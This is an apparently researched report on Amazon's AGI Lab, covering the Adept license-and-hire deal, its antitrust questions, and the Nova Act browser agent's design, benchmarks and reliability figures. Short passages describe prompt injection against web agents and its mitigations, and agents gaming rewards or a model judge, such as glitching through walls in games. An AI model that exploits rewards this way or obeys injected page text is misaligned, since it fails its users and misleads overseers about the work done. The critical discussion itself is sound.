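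Some of his other remarks are more useful to the critics. He guessed that there were fewer than 150 people in the world whom he would trust with a huge computing budget to train a leading model. If so, moving even a handful of them from a startup to Amazon could matter a lot. He also accepted that these deals affect people's decisions about joining a startup, since the founders may leave. A founder, he said, has to make sure everyone on the team is treated "pro rata and equally". The Adept deal doesn't seem to have met that standard, because no payment to the staff who stayed has been reported.

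Amazon could probably have bought the whole company for about the same total, so money does not explain the structure either. The deal was faster than a purchase, and it let Amazon avoid taking on a business it didn't want, with its customers and about 25 more employees. Both advantages probably appealed to Amazon. Albergotti notes that takeovers of startups had fallen sharply under Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, so Amazon had reason to expect a purchase would be slow.

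### Whether the deal harmed competition

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Courts have to predict that effect and can look beyond a company's current sales. A September 2026 article by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, discusses how this might apply to license-and-hire deals. It mentions Adept as an example but doesn't judge the deal.

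One case it describes involved a coal producer with large past sales. Most of its reserves were depleted or already promised to customers, so the Supreme Court accepted that it was a weaker competitor than those sales suggested. A startup, by contrast, could have few sales now but a good chance of becoming an important rival. In 2023 another court accepted that companies developing cancer tests were already competing, although only one had begun to sell its test. Adept's lack of a finished product would therefore not have protected the deal.

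There is some evidence that Adept could have become a rival to Amazon. Investors had valued it at $1 billion or more, its models did well for their size, and Amazon had its own team working on the same problem. But Adept was a bit like the coal producer. Its reputation came from models it had already trained, and it was running out of the money it needed to train better ones. Several much richer companies were also starting to build agents. Without Amazon, Adept would most likely have gone to another large company or shrunk into the kind of business it became anyway.

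FTC commissioner Mark Meador has warned that companies may hire talented people just to keep them away from rivals, which he compared to buying a company to kill it. That doesn't fit Amazon's deal, which gave Adept's researchers a team, a large budget and a product to build. The deal better fits the broader worry that fewer employers would be competing for a small group of experts, but one startup with about 75 employees probably made little difference to that competition.

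Amazon seems, in effect, to have acquired most of Adept's research operation, though the deal did not take the legal form of an acquisition. It probably had no duty to report the deal under the rules as the agencies applied them in 2024, and if it had reported the deal, they would probably have approved it. The critics' stronger argument is that regulators should have had the chance to review the deal before the staff moved.

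### Three similar deals

Three other license-and-hire deals from 2024 help show how unusual Adept's was. Inflection made Pi, a chatbot meant to be a supportive companion. Character.AI also made chatbots, and Covariant developed AI for robots. Covariant's founders included Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who later took on a much larger role at Amazon. The details of these deals come mainly from Fridman.

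| Deal | People who moved | License | Price | Regulators' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | The chief executive and nearly all of about 70 employees | Non-exclusive | $650 million, of which $30 million was for an agreement not to sue | UK, EU and German authorities considered it a merger but did not block it; the FTC had published no finding by May 2026 |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Five co-founders and about two thirds of the staff | Non-exclusive | About $330 million | Informal FTC inquiry; no known outcome |
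| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | The founders and 30 employees | Non-exclusive | $2.7 billion | Justice Department inquiry, according to press reports; no known outcome |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | The founders and about a quarter of the staff | Non-exclusive | $380 million | A whistleblower criticized the deal; no known action |

Adept's deal was the cheapest of the four. The prices also bore little relation to the number of people hired. Google paid more than $80 million for each person who moved from Character.AI, while Amazon's license fee for Adept came to between $6 million and $7 million per person. This supports Fridman's view that the large companies were paying for something other than ordinary labor, although Character.AI's technology may also have been worth more to Google than Adept's was to Amazon.

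Only the Inflection deal has led to published findings. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the substance of the deal as well as its legal form, and decided in 2024 that Microsoft had in effect acquired at least part of Inflection. That made the deal a "relevant merger situation", which the authority could investigate. The authority then cleared the deal because it was unlikely to reduce competition substantially in the UK.

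The European Commission and the German competition authority also considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger. The Commission found that Microsoft had received everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and foundation models, and noted that Inflection had announced a move into a different business after the deal. It closed the case when the seven member states that had referred the deal withdrew their requests. The German authority couldn't take the matter further because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

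These findings weaken the argument that Adept's change of direction made its deal harmless. The Commission took Inflection's change of direction as a sign that its old business had moved to Microsoft. The case for calling Adept's deal a merger is weaker, though, because about a third of Adept's staff stayed and kept working on its existing product. The British reasoning could still cover Adept, since the UK authority needed to find only that Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection. None of this binds US courts, and the UK authority cleared Microsoft's deal even though it classed the deal as a merger.

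### US regulators in 2025 and 2026

US regulators became more interested in these deals after Amazon finished this one. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a staff report on the large cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, mainly investments such as Amazon's in Anthropic. WilmerHale later noted that press reports during 2025 also described Justice Department investigations of license-and-hire deals. One, in May, concerned Google and Character.AI.

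The FTC took up the subject again in January 2026, when its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to examine whether companies should have reported such deals and whether some had broken the rule against avoiding the reporting requirement. He didn't think a single rule could cover every case but said the FTC might issue guidance. In February, according to Torys, several senators wrote to both agencies calling the deals "de facto mergers".

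Kowarski (2026) reported that in March an FTC official warned technology companies that hiring a rival's workers en masse in high-value deals without filing could break both the notification law and the Clayton Act. A week later Ferguson raised the issue again while asking for public comments on the notification rules, after a federal court had thrown out a revised version of them (Fortes, 2026). Amazon had no such warning when it made the Adept deal in June 2024.

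Ferguson went into more detail in a June interview with MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation. He said the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed, which matters because they are so hard to undo afterward. It was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient. He also told companies they no longer needed "clever ways to get around the antitrust laws", since his FTC would not hold up a legal deal. He was less worried about harm, and his reasoning would have helped Amazon. He thought competition between language model developers was so strong that companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival.

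The most serious US investigation so far concerns the chipmaker Nvidia. In December 2025, the company announced a $17 billion deal with Groq, a startup that designs AI chips, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia took a non-exclusive license and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. The price was about fifty times what Amazon reportedly paid for Adept's license. Soon afterward, the Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia had chosen this structure to avoid review, and it has sent the company a formal request for information.

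In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. It may also struggle to prove its case, because antitrust cases usually depend on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control. Nvidia says that the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers. Stanciuc replies that this defends the result without answering whether Nvidia designed the deal to escape scrutiny. Luan declined to answer the same question about Amazon's deal.

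## What the lab was set up to build, December 2024

A little over five months after the deal, Amazon gave the people from Adept their own lab in San Francisco, as TechCrunch's *Amazon forms a new AI agent-focused lab led by Adept co-founder* (2024) reported on December 9. Luan ran the lab and worked closely with Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon from Covariant that August and also worked for its robotics business. Amazon had introduced its Nova models a week earlier, as The Robot Report's *Amazon opens AI lab in San Francisco* (2024) noted, and had doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion.

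In *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco*, Luan and Abbeel wrote that the lab would start by developing "new foundational capabilities" for useful agents that act in the digital and physical worlds. That meant working on basic skills that many products could use later. The announcement did not name a product.

### The research aims

Luan and Abbeel wanted agents that could act in the real world, learn from human feedback, correct their own course and infer people's goals. They were particularly excited about learned world models, extending agents to physical environments, and combining language models with reinforcement learning to solve reasoning and planning. They didn't explain these terms, but Luan discussed most of them in 2025, on the podcast Unsupervised Learning (*David Luan*, 2025) and in his conversation with Heath.

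Taking actions in the real world includes working in software. Luan and Abbeel mentioned computers, web browsers and code interpreters, which run the code a model writes. Luan gave Heath a more ambitious example, finding a drug that binds to a particular receptor. A chatbot would summarize the research and suggest things to try, while an agent would operate the laboratory's machines, look at the result, choose the next experiment and continue until it found something that worked.

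In learning from human feedback, people usually judge a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. This is most useful for tasks such as legal argument or diagnosis, where no program can check the answer the way tests can check code. Luan said on the podcast that his team was trying to learn what people want from such tasks and would then use reinforcement learning to satisfy those preferences.

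Agents need to correct course because web pages change and pop-ups appear. Luan said that a model that only imitates its training data tends to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. He told Heath he wanted agents that were about 99% reliable on office tasks. By a rough calculation, an agent that can't recover from mistakes would reach that level on a 20-step task only if it made no more than about one mistake in every 2,000 steps. If it noticed and fixed nine out of ten mistakes, it could make about one in every 200.

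People rarely spell out everything they want, so an agent also has to infer their goals. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight may not want one with a nine-hour layover. Luan treated inferring goals as a later stage of the work, after an agent had learned to plan and follow instructions.

Luan had argued since 2020 that developers would have to combine language models with reinforcement learning. A language model learns by predicting the next word in existing text, so training penalizes it for producing anything new. Reinforcement learning can discover new things, as it did for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. But a model that starts from nothing would take far too long to rediscover human language or learn to file taxes by trial and error. The combination starts with what people already know and improves on it. By early 2025, reasoning models from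 OpenAI and DeepSeek had shown that this worked for math and code. Luan thought agents were harder because an agent makes a series of decisions that each change the situation, and it sometimes has to backtrack, while a math problem ends in a single answer, however long the model thinks.

A world model predicts what will happen next, particularly the results of an action. It is "learned" if the system builds it from data or experience instead of programmer-written rules. Luan's example was an agent that recognizes that the delete button is probably dangerous. An agent with a good world model can compare plans before it acts, and can detect a problem when the screen doesn't match its prediction.

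Physical environments mean robots, which were Abbeel's field. Luan saw digital agents as a cheap way to solve some of the hard problems of physical agents before paying for real-world equipment. This is plausible for planning and recovering from mistakes, but less so for grip and balance, which a browser agent never has to deal with.

These were all sensible directions for an agent lab, but Luan and Abbeel gave no benchmark, success rate or date for judging whether the lab had succeeded.

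### A small team with a lot of computing power

Luan and Abbeel wanted to combine "the agility of a startup with the resources of Amazon". They planned to keep the team small so that each researcher had as much computing power as possible. They didn't say how much computing power Amazon had promised.

Luan later explained to Heath why he thought small teams were better. At a software company, one engineer can work on the save button and another on cloud storage, fairly independently. A foundation model is a single product, and each decision about its training interferes with all the others, often unpredictably. Adding people therefore makes the work harder to coordinate, and Luan said he would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred of middling ability. He also thought a researcher who joined an organization of 3,000 would never get to try out their own ideas, because so many senior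 people would be ahead of them.

The lab planned to hire a few dozen people, including some from physics, mathematics and quantitative finance, regardless of experience. On the podcast Luan said he had become more convinced of the value of hiring people early in their careers, because the best way to build models changes every couple of years and people too used to the old way can slow a team down. But he wanted newcomers to work alongside a few veterans who had learned from earlier training attempts.

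Amazon seems to have kept the lab to its planned size. GeekWire reported in July 2026 that the lab started with several dozen people from Adept and, according to The Information, peaked at about 80 people.

Luan and Abbeel also said that each team would have the freedom to work quickly and "the long-term commitment" to take on risky research with large potential benefits. In August 2025, Luan told Heath that Amazon let the lab run fairly independently because it recognized that a startup's habits helped teams work fast.

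It is unclear whether the "long-term commitment" was Amazon's to the lab or the researchers' to the work, and Luan and Abbeel gave no budget or number of years. Luan said on the podcast that Amazon had set up the lab largely because people at its highest levels believed that AGI required new research breakthroughs. That gave the lab strong support for as long as those people stayed in charge and continued to believe it, but it did not oblige Amazon to keep the lab open.

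### What the announcement left out

TechCrunch's headline accurately called the AGI Lab an "AI agent-focused lab". Luan and Abbeel did not set human-level AI as a goal, and their announcement used "AGI" only in the names of the lab and Amazon's wider AGI team.

Other news reports were more dramatic. Bloomberg had already linked the Adept hires to AI that thinks like a human. Puck's *Amazon's A.G.I. Prime* (2025) described the lab as still "chasing the dream" of AGI after others had given it up, and said some would call the idea a fantasy. But it also explained that the lab defined AGI much as Adept had and did not aim to replace human labor. When Amazon closed the lab, The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* treated the closure as Amazon's exit from a race to build the most advanced AI.

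The lab's leaders were partly responsible for the confusion. Luan often talked about AGI and defined it in two ways. On the podcast in February 2025, he defined it as a model that can do anything useful a human does on a computer, or can learn to as fast as a human generalist. In August he told Heath it was a model that could help people with whatever they wanted to do on a computer. The August version sounds like a very good assistant, while the February version covers most of the work of programmers, accountants and lawyers and is narrower than human-level AI mainly because it leaves out physical work. Reporters who thought Luan was aiming for something close to AGI were right about his ambitions, but Amazon did not state them in the lab's founding announcement.

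The lab's mandate also excluded Amazon's main models. Luan and Abbeel credited Nova to the "broader AGI team" and said the lab would build on that team's work. Prasad led the team and, according to Fortune, oversaw the development of the Nova models. So Amazon had not asked Luan to catch up with OpenAI's or Google's general-purpose models. His lab did contribute some technology to Nova, and its browser agent, Nova Act, used a version of Nova that Amazon had trained to operate user interfaces.

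Heath raised an obvious weakness in this division of work. Nova was not in the same class as Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini, so the lab was building on a weaker model than its main rivals had. Luan replied that a newcomer shouldn't try to catch up on old methods. He argued that whenever the method for training leading models changes, the leaders have to discard some of what they have optimized, giving others a chance. He thought Google's Gemini had caught up this way when models began to handle images, and the Chinese company DeepSeek when they began to reason. He expected agents to be the next such change.

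His examples are good, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both released computer-use agents before Nova Act came out. Luan had also said in February that he used to expect a lead in one kind of model to carry over to the next, but had seen very little of that. This supports his view that Amazon could overtake the leaders, but it also suggests that Adept's early start on agents was worth less than Amazon might have hoped, and that any lead the lab gained could disappear just as quickly.

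### Luan's case for agents

In March 2025 Luan told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". This follows partly from his definition of AGI as a model that can do anything on a computer. If existing models can talk but can't reliably use a computer, then agents are what is missing.

Luan also had a more substantial argument, that agents need to learn by acting. He described next-word prediction to Heath as "behavioral cloning", because the model copies what people have written and learns which word tends to come next without learning why that word is right. That is good enough for conversation, and some randomness even helps with creative writing. But an agent making decisions has to predict what its actions will cause, and he thought it could learn this only by acting and seeing the results. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Andrej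 Karpathy, he said nobody would teach an agent tennis by having it watch videos 99% of the time and play for the remaining 1%.

Luan still saw a use for training models to copy people. Good examples can teach a model the basics of a task, and people can show it what good and bad results look like when the task is loosely defined. But he expected trial and error to replace the large amounts of human data that companies were buying to make slightly better models. His lab planned to let agents practice in simulated versions of the software people use at work, including software for accounting, engineering design and medical records. Luan believed that learning the consequences of actions across so many fields was one of the main things still missing for AGI.

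Amazon also had a commercial reason to want this. AWS rents out servers and storage, which developers combine into larger systems. Luan expected agents to become the basic building blocks of computing, and he thought Amazon needed to be good at supplying them.

Heath objected that even the best language models still made things up and lied confidently, and he found the idea of giving such a system access to a bank account terrifying. Luan answered that this came from training models to imitate, and that his lab was training agents differently. Later work at the lab partly supports him. Amazon (2026) reported in April that language models that reason carefully in text often start guessing when they have to click buttons and fill out forms to give the same answers, so skill with text doesn't automatically become skill at acting. But the finding also raises a doubt about Luan's plan. If a model's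 reasoning can fail to carry over from text to a browser, an agent's skills may also fail to carry over from simulated software to real software.

Jacob Efron, the podcast's host, brought up the AI researcher Yann LeCun's doubts about whether language models can ever think originally. Luan said there were already counterexamples, including AlphaGo and OpenAI's early work on simple video games, in which the algorithms learned to finish levels faster by glitching through walls. These examples show that reinforcement learning can find solutions people haven't thought of. But in the video game example, the algorithm got a high score by exploiting a fault in the game, and a company would not want an agent to exploit faults in a similar way when balancing its accounts.

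The problem gets worse when there is no clear score. Luan's solution was to have a model judge the results. He said models are usually better at recognizing good work than at producing it, so an agent can keep trying until it judges its work good enough. He also pointed to signs that models trained on checkable problems had improved at similar but fuzzier ones. But the agent may learn to get good scores from the judge without doing the task well. According to Summify's *Why AI Agents Don't Actually Understand You*, a summary of a 2026 podcast interview, Luan's former colleague Danielle Perszyk made a similar criticism of training models on one task after another. She said this can encourage them to exploit the reward, and that getting better at one task may not help with the next.

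### Perszyk's case for agents that help people think

Perszyk, a cognitive scientist, led the lab's team on human-computer interaction. In her conference talk, AI Engineer's *Useful General Intelligence* (2025), she contrasted AI's founders, who in 1956 wanted to build machines that think, with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted machines that would help people think. She thought most of the AI industry had followed AI's founders, and she wanted the lab to follow Engelbart. Adept had already used the phrase "useful general intelligence" to describe part of its original plan, and Amazon used it again in January 2026 in *Tune in*, which announced the lab's podcast.

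In *The modern productivity paradox*, Perszyk complained that office workers spend their days switching between tabs, searching through messages and entering the same information in several systems. She compared an agent to the part of the brain that takes over a skill after enough practice. A beginner has to think about every detail, while an expert does the routine parts automatically and can pay attention to something harder. An agent would free people's attention in the same way by handling the routine parts of computer work.

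She also had a theory of general intelligence, quite different from Luan's. She called it a "category error" to think that general intelligence could exist inside a single machine. In her account, human intelligence became flexible because our ancestors learned to infer what others were thinking and to use each other's knowledge. Language developed alongside this ability and strengthened it. An agent would therefore need a model of its user's mind. She didn't think engineers could build one directly, but expected it to emerge if people and agents worked together in the same digital environment and the agents learned from those interactions.

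This gives a reason for the lab's aim of inferring people's goals, and it also changes what reliability means. In Amazon's *Designing AI interfaces that align with how people actually work* (February 2026), Perszyk said that a reliable agent has to understand the user's preferences and goals as well as click in the right place. She pointed out that many conversations have no right answer, so a method that rewards only correct answers will miss much of what people do together.

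Perszyk also took seriously the risk that agents could leave people thinking less. She mentioned the hours people lose to scrolling, the echo chambers that recommendation systems create and the way autocomplete can cut a thought short. According to Summify's account of her later interview, people who accept an AI system's writing suggestions may change their argument without noticing, and everyone's writing may become more alike. She proposed giving users precise control and building agents with different perspectives. If a student kept asking for answers, an agent that understood the student would notice the gap in their knowledge and start teaching.

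That would be a good agent to have, but it isn't clear who would pay for it. Perszyk's own example of Nova Act's value to businesses was saving them a lot of time by filling out forms. A company that buys an agent for this can use the saved time for more interesting work or employ fewer people, and the lab had no control over which. Perszyk wanted to measure whether agents improved people's creativity, strategic thinking and concentration, which would have been a real test of her idea. She presented no such measurements in the talk or the essay.

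Her claim about single machines is also open to doubt. People need others to learn language and most of their skills, but someone working alone can still solve a new problem. A language model, too, has learned from the writing of millions of people. The social origins of human intelligence don't prove that a machine can't have general intelligence by itself. Perszyk had already argued that language models don't really understand language, because they don't know that words refer to things that minds make up. That claim is hard to test, but her more modest point, that an agent is more useful if it knows what its user is trying to do, doesn't depend on it.

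Perszyk wrote that people had to "babysit" models through most multi-step tasks, but that developers could train them to reliably click icons and type into search fields. The lab would begin with those small actions and let developers combine them into longer workflows.

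## Nova Act, the lab's product, March to December 2025

The lab's first release was Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser, along with a software kit for building agents on it. Amazon released both as a free research preview on March 31, 2025. Luan told VentureBeat that Nova Act was a tool for developers and not "a chatbot you talk to for fun", and told GeekWire that the lab wanted to see what they would do with it. The kit was open source but worked only with Nova Act, which was closed.

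In its launch post, Amazon imagined agents that could one day organize a wedding, but for now it expected developers to combine small commands with ordinary code. Adept Workflow Language, which the remaining company was still promoting, worked in much the same way. For the time being, both the former Adept team at Amazon and the company it had left had stopped relying on a single plain request.

### How a Nova Act agent works

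Older automation scripts look for a particular button or field in a page's code, so they break when the page changes, and each one works on only one site. AWS's *Amazon Nova Act SDK (preview)* gives the example of a company that checks professional licenses on 50 state websites and has to build a separate automation for each. Nova Act works from a picture of the page, so the same instructions can often work on sites with different layouts.

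A developer writes a Python program that contains commands in plain English. AWS's *What is Amazon Nova Act?* calls each command an "act". An act consists of steps, and in each step the model looks at the page once and takes one action.

In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Nova Act ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday. A developer could build a similar program that reuses a login after the customer signs in to the restaurant's site once by hand, as Amazon did in its sample for the salad chain Sweetgreen. On Tuesday afternoon, a scheduler would start the program, which would open a browser without showing a window. Its first command to Nova Act would be to add a particular salad to the cart.

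The kit now takes a screenshot and sends it to Amazon's servers with the command. The model writes a short line of reasoning (perhaps that it should open the menu) and chooses an action. After a safety check, the kit carries out the action with Playwright, Microsoft's open-source tool for controlling browsers. Then it takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model decides that the salad is in the cart.

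The model may be wrong about that, so the program should check before it spends money. It can have Nova Act report the items and the total in a fixed format, and ordinary code can compare them with what the customer wanted. If the cart contains two salads, the program stops and sends an alert. If everything matches, a second command chooses the delivery time and a third places the order. The same model reads the cart, so the check can fail, but a separate question about the total will catch many mistakes. Since December 2025 developers have also been able to make the agent wait for a person's approval, or have a person take over the browser.

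Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the kit's manual, recommends very explicit commands. For example, a developer looking for a hotel should give the city, dates, number of guests and maximum price, and say where to stop, rather than just ask for a cheap hotel with good reviews. The manual says Nova Act works most reliably on tasks of fewer than 30 steps. AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, a service card on the product's uses and limits, gives maximums of 100 steps per task and 30 minutes per browser session.

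To enter a password, the developer has Nova Act click on the password field and then uses ordinary code to type the password, so the model never receives it as part of a command. But if sensitive information is visible on the page during a later command, it will appear in the screenshots.

A web page can also contain text meant to trick the agent into doing something its user didn't ask for, an attack called prompt injection. AWS trained Nova Act to resist these attacks but says it can't guarantee the agent will resist them all. It recommends limiting the agent to a list of approved sites, and the kit blocks file uploads unless the developer allows them. For the salad order, a list containing only the restaurant and its payment page would remove most of the danger, but an agent that searches the open web is harder to protect.

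### Why the lab chose small steps

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. Reaching 90% requires about 99.5% per step.

The lab had run into this problem itself. Amazon's *What makes browser use hard for AI Agents?*, from October 2025, explains that planning, finding the right element on the page and clicking it each failed some of the time, and that together these failures made the system useless in practice. The lab therefore left planning for later and concentrated on finding and operating elements.

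Even clicking a button was difficult to automate. When a person clicks, the browser registers a series of events, including the pointer moving and the mouse button going down and coming up. A website can respond to any of these events and may depend on their order. The lab's early software called the browser's click function, which often worked but failed on sites that relied on the whole series. The lab then imitated the full series, which was more reliable but took a lot of maintenance and still failed in some cases. Finally, the lab switched to Playwright, which had a large community of developers to find and fix unusual cases.

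Breaking a job into smaller commands helps because the instructions are clearer and the program can check the result and try again, though the number of steps stays the same. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. If the program notices every failed step and repeats it once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 95% of the time.

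That calculation is too optimistic, because failures are often not independent. An agent that misunderstands a calendar on its first attempt will probably misunderstand it on the second. If half of the failures repeat, the 20-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. Some steps are also risky to repeat. If the restaurant's site freezes after the agent places the order, trying again may place a second order.

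But failures that share a cause can also make an agent more useful than the basic formula suggests. An agent might work perfectly on 95 out of 100 websites and fail at every step on the other five. Its average success rate per step would be 95%, but it would also complete 95% of its tasks, and a company could find out which five sites to avoid. Agents can also sometimes correct their own mistakes, so a wrong click needn't ruin the task. The 36% figure is better treated as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast for a particular agent.

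### The March 2025 tests

Amazon compared the first version of Nova Act with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's computer-use agent (CUA) on three public benchmarks of single actions. For each item, the model received an instruction, usually to click on a named element, and had to find that element on the screen. ScreenSpot Web Text uses elements with text, ScreenSpot Web Icon uses visual elements such as icons, and GroundUI Web uses a mix. The scores are the share of correct answers.

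| Benchmark | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon | 0.879 | 0.854 | 0.806 |
| GroundUI Web | 0.805 | 0.825 | 0.823 |

Nova Act did best on text, where it made about 6 mistakes per 100 items and Claude made 10. That lead is useful because small differences grow over a long task. If a task had 20 independent steps, each as hard as these items, Nova Act would complete it about 28% of the time and Claude about 12%, which is too low for either to run unattended.

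Amazon's own table shows that Nova Act came last on GroundUI Web, though by only two percentage points. The Decoder's *Nova Act is Amazon's foray into agentic AI that navigates your browser* (2025) incorrectly reported that Nova Act had beaten its rivals on this benchmark too.

Amazon ran all of these tests, including those of its competitors' models. It said other prompts hadn't improved the results but further work on the prompts might. It also reported scores above 90% on internal tests, which nobody outside the company could check. Those tests covered date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups, which often confuse agents.

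Amazon did not publish a score on any of the common tests of whole tasks, such as WebVoyager, which requires agents to finish jobs on real websites. It pointed out that the best models completed only 30% to 60% of the tasks in many such tests, and said it had concentrated on reliable building blocks instead. That focus fit the product's design, but developers care about finished jobs, and they could not tell from the published scores whether Nova Act's more accurate clicking led to more of them.

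These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, yusu's *Computer Use* judged computer-use agents still far from practical because they completed 30% to 60% of mostly simple tasks in academic tests, while many real uses needed about 95%. Agents improved quickly after that. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests whole tasks on a computer, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists OpenAI's computer-use model at 31.3% in July 2025. UiPath's *Technical Tuesday* later reported 67.1% for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the leading labs have released stronger models since.

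Researchers then made the tasks much longer. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a 2026 benchmark of 108 tasks on desktop and web software, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. By late 2026, the challenge for the best agents had shifted from finding the right button to finishing an hour or more of professional work.

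UiPath's result was also awkward for Amazon's strategy. UiPath, one of the automation vendors Adept had set out to replace in 2022, took first place by building on another company's general-purpose model. Luan had gone to Amazon partly to avoid running a business built on someone else's model. If general models were becoming this good at using computers, a specialized browser model had to offer customers something else, such as a lower price or greater reliability on routine work.

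### The AWS release and its benchmark results

Amazon opened a limited preview of Nova Act for business customers in July 2025, adding AWS's access controls and data storage. It made Nova Act generally available as an AWS service on December 2, according to AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025). The new version ran on a customized Nova 2 Lite, a fast, inexpensive model from Amazon's second Nova generation. The lab trained the model together with the browser-control software, partly by letting it practice on simulated websites.

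Developers could now try commands on a web page without writing code, refine the program in a code editor and then run it on Amazon's servers. AWS recorded the screenshots, the model's reasoning and its actions from each run, so developers could see where a task had gone wrong. The service was available from only one AWS region, in Virginia, and worked best with commands in English.

This time Amazon reported results on whole tasks. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* says that Nova Act outperformed other models on the basic level of WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, and on both versions of REAL Bench. AGI, Inc.'s *Introducing REAL Bench* describes that benchmark as a small working internet, with near-exact copies of popular sites. An agent might have to order food or book a place to stay on one of these copies, and a program checks whether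 it succeeded. Completing such tasks is a much better test of Nova Act's purpose than clicking on a named button.

At AWS's annual conference that week, a member of the lab said Nova Act had beaten models of similar size, such as Anthropic's Haiku, and even much larger ones like Sonnet. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

Nova Act does less well on an outside leaderboard, Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, where a model called nova-act-v1.0 ranks eighth with 63.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads with 74.7%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Amazon had used for comparison in March, scores 71.8% in its best entry. Nova Act is slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, which scores 61.8%.

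That ranking does not refute Amazon's claim, though. Not every model attempted every task, so the averages may cover different tasks. The record also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode twice, once at 71.8% and once at 41.1%, which suggests that the choice of tasks or the software around the model can change a score by more than the gap between Nova Act and the leader. Nova Act was probably competitive with much more expensive models on this kind of task, but Amazon's claim that it was the best still lacks independent support.

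### What "90% reliability" meant

AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* advertised "over 90% task reliability at scale". Amazon had used similar numbers all year, but not always for the same thing. In March, the 90% was for small actions such as picking a date. By July, Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* was reporting more than 90% "end-to-end" reliability, meaning on whole tasks, for early business customers. That is far more impressive, since 20 separate actions at 90% each would all succeed only about 12% of the time.

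The December figure referred to tasks such as updating a customer's record in a sales database. At the conference, the lab's speaker said early customers were seeing this reliability on workflows they were putting into production. Amazon didn't say how many customers, workflows or runs it had counted, or how long the tasks were.

The figure is also likely to be higher than a new customer's first result. Companies adjust the commands and confirm that a workflow works before putting it into production, and they drop the ones that keep failing, so the 90% describes workflows that had already passed a test. AWS seems to recognize this, since it tells customers in its service card to measure reliability on their own websites. AWS counts a run as successful if the agent completes the task as instructed, makes no error that a person has to fix, and meets standards of safety and fairness.

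Whether 90% is enough depends on what happens the other 10% of the time. Luan told VentureBeat in March that nobody would keep using an agent that deleted the database one time in ten when it was supposed to update a Salesforce record. An agent that stops and asks for help one time in ten can still save a lot of work. Amazon's October post mentioned workflows that might run 10,000 times a day. At 90% reliability, such a workflow would fail 1,000 times a day, and a company would need people to deal with the failures or a reliable way to detect failed runs and repeat them.

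In a 2026 article, Amazon called 90% the threshold at which automation becomes "genuinely useful" for businesses. This was lower than the 99% Luan had said he wanted for office tasks and the 95% Adept had claimed for its business customers in 2023. Adept's figure was even less clearly defined, so the comparison does not show that the lab's agents had got worse. It does suggest that after two years, and with Amazon's money, the lab still had no figure that settled how reliable its agents were.

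### Alexa+ and the business customers

Alexa+, the new version of Amazon's voice assistant, was the first large product to use Nova Act. Alexa+ normally connects to a company's service through an API, which lets programs send it requests directly. If the company doesn't offer a suitable API, Nova Act can operate its website instead. Amazon demonstrated this in March 2025 with Thumbtack, a site for hiring people to do jobs around the house.

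Mark Yoshitake, whose group had taken in some of Adept's product designers, said in July that Nova Act let his team leave the browser work to the lab and concentrate on payments and customers' accounts. Amazon presented Nova Act's use in Alexa+ as a way to reach millions of users, but did not report how many Alexa+ requests went through Nova Act. Alexa+ also ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, so it did not demonstrate Amazon's models alone.

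Filling out forms was an obvious business use for Nova Act. Rackspace Technology worked with the health company Alvee to register people for public benefits, and Amazon reported that a single command had led to 93 successful steps. An agent with 99% reliability per step would complete 93 independent steps only about 39% of the time, so the run was impressive, but it was little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Alvee forecast a 30% rise in successful registrations. The travel company Navan used one script to fill out payment forms for many hotel brands, and said that its earlier attempts with other computer-use tools had failed.

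Many of the other named customers used Nova Act to test their own websites. Hertz had it create, change and cancel car reservations, and reported that testing now took hours instead of weeks. Tyler Technologies, which makes software for governments, turned test instructions written for people into automatic tests. AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* product page also quotes the PGA TOUR, which tests its sites across several countries and time zones. Testing suits an agent that makes occasional mistakes, because a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time but doesn't affect a customer's booking. A missed fault is more serious, though no worse than having no test.

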